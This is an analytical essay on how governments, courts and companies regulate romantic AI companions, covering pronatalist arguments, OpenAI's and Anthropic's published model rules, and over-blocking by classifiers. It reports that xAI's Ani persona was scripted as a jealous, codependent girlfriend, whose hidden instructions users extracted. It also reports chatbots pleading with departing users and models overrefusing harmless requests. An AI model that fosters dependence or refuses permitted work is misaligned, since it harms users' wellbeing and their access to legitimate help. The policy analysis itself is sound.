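A government could openly restrict AI partners to raise births, though it is disputed whether Beijing's companion rules had that aim. Low birth rates are a legitimate public concern because today's children will one day pay for pensions and care for the old, including people who had no children, while their parents bear much of the cost of raising them. But governments can act on this concern without restricting anyone, for example by paying for childcare and parental leave.

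To justify limiting AI partners, a government would need evidence that the limits would lead to more births, and there is none so far. Even with such evidence, it would have to explain why it could not get the same result by helping people who already want children.

Pensions funded by other people's children give a state no special reason to restrict people with chatbots. A defender of limits might argue that people who expect such a pension owe something in return, but that would also apply to monks and childless married couples, and all of them can contribute through taxes. Few governments would say that a woman owes them a child. Mill agreed that society may demand some contributions, such as giving evidence in court or sharing in the country's defence. But he rejected punishing adults for neglecting themselves on the pretext that they were withholding benefits "which society does not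 pretend it has a right to exact".

Critics of population policy cannot easily rely on Mill, however. He thought that having more than a few children in an overcrowded country was a serious offence against workers, because it drove down wages, and that a state could forbid couples to marry unless they could support a family. A pronatalist could reverse the argument and say that childlessness harms others in an ageing country.

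Mill might reply that causing harm is different from failing to help, and that only exceptional cases justify forcing people to help. But the harm to wages is about as indirect as the harm to pensions. The same reasoning would also justify a state in either raising or lowering the number of births, and China has tried to do both within a lifetime.

The most serious criticism draws on Kant's principle that we must never treat people merely as means. Every state uses people as means when it taxes them or calls them for jury service, but it asks for a limited contribution and mostly leaves their private lives alone. A state that took away a woman's chatbot partner in the hope that she would have a baby would be treating her love life as a way to fund pensions, without considering her happiness.

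Men would lose their chatbots too, but the policy would succeed only if women gave birth, so critics say it uses women above all. Song Wenxin, the designer in Chengdu, made a similar complaint.

Births are also a poor guide to who needs help. A government that cared only about births would have its strongest reason to act against the content woman, who needs no help. It would have hardly any reason to help the dependent man if he were seventy, even if his chatbot partner had replaced his friends.

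A pronatalist can still welcome a rule that is justified on other grounds. A ban on manipulative goodbyes by chatbots would not be wrong just because it happened to lead to more marriages.

### Which rules each position permits

| Position | Fifteen-year-old | Content adult | Dependent adult | Manipulated adult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mill's harm principle | Bans or parental controls | Honest notices | Warnings; action if he neglects a duty to others | Bans on deceiving or pressing users |
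| Soft paternalism | Bans or parental controls | Honest notices | Help, and pauses until he can choose freely | Bans on deceiving or pressing users |
| Hard paternalism | Bans or parental controls | A ban, if it would leave her better off | Compulsory limits, if they would leave him better off | Bans on manipulation, and possibly on the relationship |
| Liberal neutrality | Protection that does not rank kinds of love | No rule that assumes human love is better | Help towards his own goals | Rules on fair dealing |
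| Raz's perfectionism | Protection, and lessons about relationships | Public support for human relationships, without coercion | Funded help and places to meet people | Bans on manipulation |
| Value embedding | A ban on AI partners | Design rules that protect her other relationships | Checks for dependence, and warnings | Bans on manipulation |
| Pronatalism | Limits, if they make later marriage likelier | Discouragement or a ban | Limits, if he might otherwise have children | Limits, if she might otherwise have children |

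Age checks are harder to judge because they inconvenience adults who are happy with their chatbots to protect children. Mill objected to restricting everyone's access to beer because some people would abuse it, but he was writing about adults who might harm themselves, not children. His followers could accept a quick, private check, but they would have more reason to object if the law led companies to give every adult the children's version.

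## Who decides how a model behaves when a user falls in love with it?

Companies make most of these decisions. The developer that trains the model sets the outer limits, the company that runs the app writes the chatbot's character, and users choose from the options that remain. Legislatures, courts and app stores can overrule them. But company staff have to turn a law into training examples, hidden instructions and filters before it changes the chatbot's reply to "I love you".

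### What the developers' rules say about love

OpenAI publishes its rules for its models in the Model Spec. The October 2025 edition ranks instructions by authority (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI's "root" rules rank highest, and no app or user can switch them off. OpenAI's other instructions rank next, followed by those of a developer who builds an app on the model, and then the user's. Guidelines rank lowest and give way to context, so the model may swear if a user asks it to play a realistic pirate.

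That edition added a root rule called "Respect real-world ties". The model may not engage in a relationship that "undermines the user's capacity or desire for meaningful human interactions". In OpenAI's example, a user admits to developing romantic feelings for the model and asks if that is okay. The approved reply calls the closeness natural and says the feelings are fine if they don't affect the user's real-life relationships or make them withdraw from what matters. In the rejected reply, the model claims to feel a special connection too and says it sees the user as others never could.

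Many real replies would fall between these two. For example, "I love you too" returns the user's emotion without disparaging anyone else, and it is unclear from the examples whether the model may say it.

OpenAI's rule resembles Article 8(5) of China's Measures, which also protects users' real relationships. OpenAI published its rule two months before the Chinese draft, and the company has no evident interest in the birth rate. Concern for real relationships is therefore weak evidence that a rule is meant to raise the birth rate.

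OpenAI is stricter with teenagers. In December 2025 it added principles for users aged 13 to 17, which covered romantic and sexual role play among other risks, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025). It went further in August 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) says the model should not use romantic language with minors, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens and will auto-enrol under-18s* also quotes the company as saying that the model shouldn't call itself a friend.

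OpenAI planned to relax its rules on sexual content for adults. In October 2025, the same month as the rule on real-world ties, its chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested letting ChatGPT write erotica. Built In's *ChatGPT Is Relaxing Its Rules Around Sexual Content* reports that another executive, Fidji Simo, then promised an "adult mode" for early 2026. OpenAI evidently regards sexual content and dependence as separate problems.

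The latest edition of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI says models need good judgment for situations their instructions don't address. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the five values the document is now organised around: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI also dropped much of its detailed guidance on style.

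In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new versions of the spec and found them similar in philosophy and practice. But he complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't show what the model should do in difficult cases. That is a serious weakness in guidance on romance, where difficult cases are common.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a "constitution" for them in January 2026. It relies more on general judgment than on rules about romance. Claude may give emotional support, but should also help the person find other support, and should encourage only the kind of reliance that the person would endorse on reflection. That would rule out encouraging the reliance of the dependent man who wants his friends back, but might not rule it out for the woman who is content with her chatbot partner. Claude may also play a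 character chosen by a company, but it must not deny being an AI to someone who sincerely wants to know.

### What the companion app adds

The company that runs an app writes the chatbot's character, within limits set by the model's developer. OpenAI makes some promises about ChatGPT that it encourages, but does not require, other companies to keep when they build on its models. It gives these companies broad freedom partly because it expects those that restrict their users too much to lose out to competitors.

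A company that trains its own model doesn't have to follow another developer's rules for it. In July 2025, Elon Musk's xAI added an animated companion called Ani to its chatbot Grok. According to hidden instructions that users extracted and published, Ani was to play a jealous girlfriend in a codependent relationship with the user. The reply that OpenAI rejects in its example would have fit that role.

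Character.AI and Replika have made different choices. Character.AI forbids sexually explicit chats, and in November 2025 it stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. Replika, which is meant for adults, has long let users choose whether their companion is a friend, a partner or a spouse, and has charged for the romantic options.

App stores also set limits. Apple bars overtly sexual material from its store, so a company that wants to reach iPhone users has reason to keep a virtual girlfriend's pictures tame even where the law allows more.

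A developer can also end a romance by replacing the model. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the company announced on 29 January 2026 that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, which gave people in love with a GPT-4o persona fifteen days' notice. It later gave users of another model, o3, ninety days. Companies that paid to build on GPT-4o could still use it at first, so a companion app could have kept the same partner running after ChatGPT dropped the model.

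### What courts can change

Courts can set norms without a new law. Public Knowledge's *Kids & Teens Safety Regulations for AI Chatbots Could Backfire* lists the usual claims against chatbot companies, including defective design, failure to warn, negligence and deceptive marketing. If a judge ruled that a chatbot character begging users to stay is a design defect, other companies would probably remove such pleas too. Axios' *Judges may shape AI safety before Congress does* (2026) describes how rulings could become de facto safety standards.

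So far, lawsuits have influenced companies mainly through the threat of a judgment. Character.AI was facing lawsuits from bereaved families when it barred minors from open-ended chats, though no law required it to. The lawsuits were later settled, leaving no ruling to guide other companies.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a nonprofit, wants legislators to write product liability for chatbots into law. EPIC's *People-First Chatbot Bill* compares a harmful chatbot to a charger that starts a fire or an airbag that fails to deploy. The comparison works well for a chatbot that encourages suicide but is less helpful for romance, because a charger that catches fire has malfunctioned, while a character who says "I love you" may be doing what the customer wanted.

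### How a legal rule becomes a reply

A company has several ways to make a model follow New York's rule that a chatbot may not imply a personal relationship with a minor, but all are imprecise.

The developer's staff usually write a guideline with examples of good and bad replies, and during training, people or another model score the chatbot's answers against it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that a model can give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then behave unexpectedly in new situations. For example, a model trained not to claim a relationship might instead learn to avoid the word "love", and refuse to discuss *Romeo and Juliet* with a student. *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships*, an essay from inside OpenAI, likewise attributes the behaviour of the company's models to explicit design decisions and to how those decisions generalise,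 sometimes in ways nobody intended.

Flattery is especially hard to score. "This is a strong opening paragraph" can be honest feedback or flattery, depending on the essay, so a scorer who sees only the reply can't tell which. In a romance there may be nothing to check the praise against, since nobody can mark "You have the kindest heart" as true or false from a transcript.

Personal settings make the task harder. Common Sense Media's *What We Still Need to Know About the New ChatGPT for Teens* points out that teenagers can make the chatbot warmer, friendlier and more enthusiastic, although OpenAI says it should not encourage dependence. A reply can be very warm without breaking that rule. "Welcome back! Shall we finish the algebra?" is warm but claims no feelings, whereas "I'm so happy you're back!" claims that the chatbot is happy. The model has to be warm without claiming feelings, even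 at the warmest setting.

A company can change system instructions faster than it can retrain a model. In every conversation with a New York teenager, it can include a hidden instruction that the model not claim a relationship, and remove the instruction if a court blocks the law. But the model also responds to the rest of the text, so after months of saved romantic messages and with a persona written to be devoted, its most likely reply may still be a loving one.

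Many companies therefore use an output classifier, a separate program that checks replies before the user sees them. When violations are rare, even an accurate classifier can block more lawful replies than unlawful ones. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a chatbot sends teenagers a million replies a day, of which 1,000 imply a relationship. A classifier that catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the others would block 950 unlawful replies and 9,990 lawful ones.

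Memory limits are easier to enforce in one respect, because software can check whether a saved message is more than twelve hours old. But New York restricts the reuse only of health information and personal matters, so the software also has to sort the messages. "My sister is coming on Friday" might be a personal matter or just a scheduling note, so the cautious solution is to stop reusing both kinds of message after twelve hours.

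This arrangement depends on the age gate. ChatGPT estimates users' ages and moves those it judges to be minors to the teenage version. OpenAI said in December 2025 that the system would treat users as minors if it was unsure, and that adults would have ways to verify their age. Mistaking a fifteen-year-old for an adult exposes them to an adult romance, while mistaking an adult for a minor takes away their partner until they prove their age.

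The Model Spec covers only part of this process. OpenAI notes that it describes the model and not the entire product, which also includes memory, monitoring and policy enforcement. The Spec therefore doesn't specify, for example, how long ChatGPT will remember a personal detail such as a wedding anniversary.

### Why companies remove too much

Over-compliance can be a sensible business decision. A classifier typically gives each reply a probability *p* of breaking the rule, and the company chooses how high *p* must be before it blocks the reply. If it cares only about money, it will block whenever

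*p* × *q* × *F* > *c*

where *F* is the fine, *q* is the chance that a violation leads to a fine, and *c* is what the company loses by blocking a reply.

New York's maximum fine is $25,000 per violation. Suppose that only one violation in a thousand leads to that fine, and that each blocked reply costs the company $1 in lost business. The expected fine is then $25 per violation, so the company would still save money by blocking any reply with more than a 4% chance of being unlawful, even though 24 out of 25 replies at that threshold would be lawful.

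The formula leaves out lawyers' fees and bad publicity, both of which would make the company even more cautious. The formula also suggests why China's largest companies might close whole collections of characters instead of inspecting them one by one. When a feature earns little, *c* is small, so a small legal risk is enough to make the company drop it.

The Business Council predicted that developers would restrict access to AI in New York if the bill held them liable for other companies' apps. Legislators later dropped that provision. The council also complained that the bill gave companies no chance to correct an accidental violation before paying a penalty. A grace period would reassure companies, but it would also let a careless one break the law once without penalty.

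Legislators could also adopt a standard like California's "reasonable measures", which lowers *q* for a company with good safeguards and so gives it less reason to block harmless replies. They could have auditors count the lawful conversations that a company interrupts, since regulators hear about the chatbot that told a child "I love you" but are unlikely to hear about the thousands of students whose harmless questions went unanswered.

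### How one government's rule reaches everyone

A government's strict rule can affect people in other countries. Replika, for example, responded to the Italian order by removing erotic role play for users worldwide, which the order did not require.

How much a New York rule affects users elsewhere depends partly on how a company complies. The company can apply hidden instructions, memory limits and age gates only in New York. Training is harder to confine, because users in many places share the same model. If a developer trains its model never to sound affectionate, a widower in Ohio will get the same cool replies as a teenager in Brooklyn.

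OpenAI's rules allow for local differences, but the company says that localisation should not override anything above the level of a guideline except to comply with the law. It also promises to tell the public when local laws significantly change how its models behave. That promise matters to people with AI partners, who otherwise can't tell whether a partner's sudden coldness comes from a law, a new model or a business decision.

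The decision may well be a business one. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI made GPT-6 in ChatGPT less flattering for users on the free and Go plans, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026). The main GPT-6 model stayed the same on the more expensive Plus and Pro plans. Two people on different plans whose chatbot partners had the same persona could therefore have found that only one partner had become less complimentary.

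Rules also spread when legislators copy them. Singer and Sheehan say that China's AI policy community follows American regulation closely and often adapts what it finds useful. American states copy one another too. The version that spreads may not be the strictest, particularly if companies help choose it.

### When companies help write the law

In March 2026, Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* reported that bills in Colorado, Hawaii, Arizona, Georgia, Nebraska and Idaho closely resembled an Oregon law but contained new protections for companies. All the bills except the one in Georgia exempted chatbots inside another service, which could have benefited Google and Meta. The bills also limited when victims could sue, and some left enforcement entirely to the state's attorney general.

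Hawaii's version applied its rules for children only if a company had "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty" that the user was a minor, so a company that only suspected a user was fourteen could still treat her as an adult.

Google supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona, and its representative suggested changes to the Hawaii bill at a hearing. Neither Google nor the sponsors answered Transformer's questions about the exemptions or Google's role. The bills' similar wording suggests coordination but does not show who wrote the text. Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and OpenAI, said he had not seen a model bill, but that Google had been "consistent on what they want to see".

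Bagchi also defended a narrow approach to age, arguing that companies cannot verify that a user is a minor without invading people's privacy, and that Hawaii's wording might lead them to try. Many privacy advocates share this reasonable concern, but it doesn't explain the exemption for chatbots inside other services. A teenager who falls for a character in a messaging app needs the same protection as one who falls for a character in a standalone app.

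At least five of the six states had passed a companion chatbot law by September, though not necessarily with the wording Google had supported. Sam Hiner of the Young People's Alliance, who campaigned for a different bill in Hawaii, feared that weak laws would let legislators feel they had fixed the problem.

Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* also asks Congress for a federal law to protect minors. The law would set guidelines for how AI interacts with them, require notices that chatbots are not sentient, ban gamified rewards and require a procedure for questions about self-harm. The ban on rewards could affect apps that sell gifts to raise a character's level of intimacy. But the notices would not stop a chatbot from calling itself a child's boyfriend, so much would depend on the guidelines.

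Tech Policy Press' *Google’s AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* criticises the plan for a different reason, arguing that the way it divides harms influences which ones lawmakers will treat as urgent. Google proposes a new regulator for the most powerful models, which might threaten national security, and would leave more familiar harms largely to existing law. Emotional dependence would probably be one of the familiar harms, although existing law barely addresses it.

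OpenAI influenced California's SB 1119 more openly, through its ballot measure with Common Sense Media. The company announced its own rules for teenage users on 18 August 2026, about three weeks before the governor signed the law. Both the rules and the law restrict romance with minors and try to prevent dependence.

Children can benefit from such a law even if it suits OpenAI. Legislators need to learn what models can reliably do, and a large company can tell them. But it may recommend the rules it already follows and describe anything stricter as impossible. Small competitors may then have to pay for age estimation and audits that the large company can easily afford.

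### Ways to divide the authority

Governments, companies, users and professional bodies could share these decisions in several ways. These arrangements differ in who has to answer for a bad result, and real systems mix them.

| Arrangement | Who is accountable | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The state bans specific harms | Legislators to voters; companies to courts and regulators | Harm is hard to prove, and companies decide everything else |
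| The state prescribes the chatbot's character | Legislators or regulators | Officials impose their own idea of a good relationship, and companies over-comply |
| Companies decide and publish | Companies to their customers, and sometimes to regulators | Companies can change or ignore their own rules |
| Users choose within limits | Users, and parents for their children | People choose what they will regret, from a menu the company designed |
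| Professional or public bodies write the norms | The body to its members or to the government that appointed it | Experts move slowly and may treat unusual love as an illness |

A state can ban specific harms without taking a position on romantic attachment. It can prohibit chatbots from encouraging suicide or pleading with users who want to leave, and let companies work out how to comply. California's first law partly follows this approach, because it lets injured people claim damages. Singer and Sheehan suggest that liability may suit continuing harms to individuals, while technical requirements may suit larger threats. A chatbot romance that goes wrong mostly harms the individual user. But a lawsuit comes after the damage, and a man who has lost his friends would find it hard to prove that his chatbot was the cause.

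When a state prescribes a chatbot's character, as New York does for minors, parents know in advance what it may say. But it is hard to write rules for conversations that nobody can foresee. China leaves much of the detail to technical standards, which officials can revise more easily than a law. Singer and Sheehan warn that this method could also combine vague regulations with overly prescriptive demands. The method also makes responsibility harder to trace. If a standard classified an ordinary kind word as emotional manipulation, users might not know whether to blame the regulator, the committee that drafted the standard or the company that applied it.

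Companies can correct their own rules much faster than legislatures can change laws. OpenAI revised the Model Spec five times between September 2025 and October 2026, whereas New York's second law will take effect about a year after its sponsors introduced it. OpenAI says that anyone at the company can propose a change and that staff from several departments approve the final text. The company collects public comments, but outsiders have no vote.

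Publication makes these rules easier to check. If ChatGPT tells a user to forget her friends, she can point to the rule against it, and researchers can test whether the model usually follows it. OpenAI has released a set of tests for this purpose. But *Tech Justice Law demands transparency as OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT for Teens* (So, 2026) reports an argument by Meetali Jain, who heads the legal advocacy group Tech Justice Law, that nobody can hold OpenAI to its word if it polices itself. American consumer law can treat a broken public promise as deception, but OpenAI has disclosed that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec, which would make such a case harder to win.

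Letting users choose suits a woman who is content with her chatbot partner. She could decide how affectionate it is, what it remembers and whether it sends the first message. This may not help a man who is dependent on his, since he might set a one-hour limit in the morning and remove it at midnight. A better setting would make him wait a day before a looser limit took effect. Parents would choose for their children. Axios' *Congress ramps up bipartisan AI efforts* (2026) describes a Senate bill, the CHATBOT Act, that would require companies to offer family accounts for this purpose. These would protect children with attentive parents, but do less for a teenager who turned to a chatbot because nobody at home listened.

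Professional bodies could make some of these decisions instead of politicians and companies. Psychologists know more than either about the signs of dependence, and they have ethical codes about relationships with clients. The American Psychological Association reviewed OpenAI's draft rules for teenagers, and the company set up an Expert Council on Well-Being and AI in October 2025. But OpenAI decides whether to follow these experts' advice.

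An independent body with real authority would need public funding, access to companies' test results and members who have had AI partners themselves. Psychologists can judge when a relationship is making someone ill, but they have no special authority on whether a healthy adult ought to prefer a human partner.
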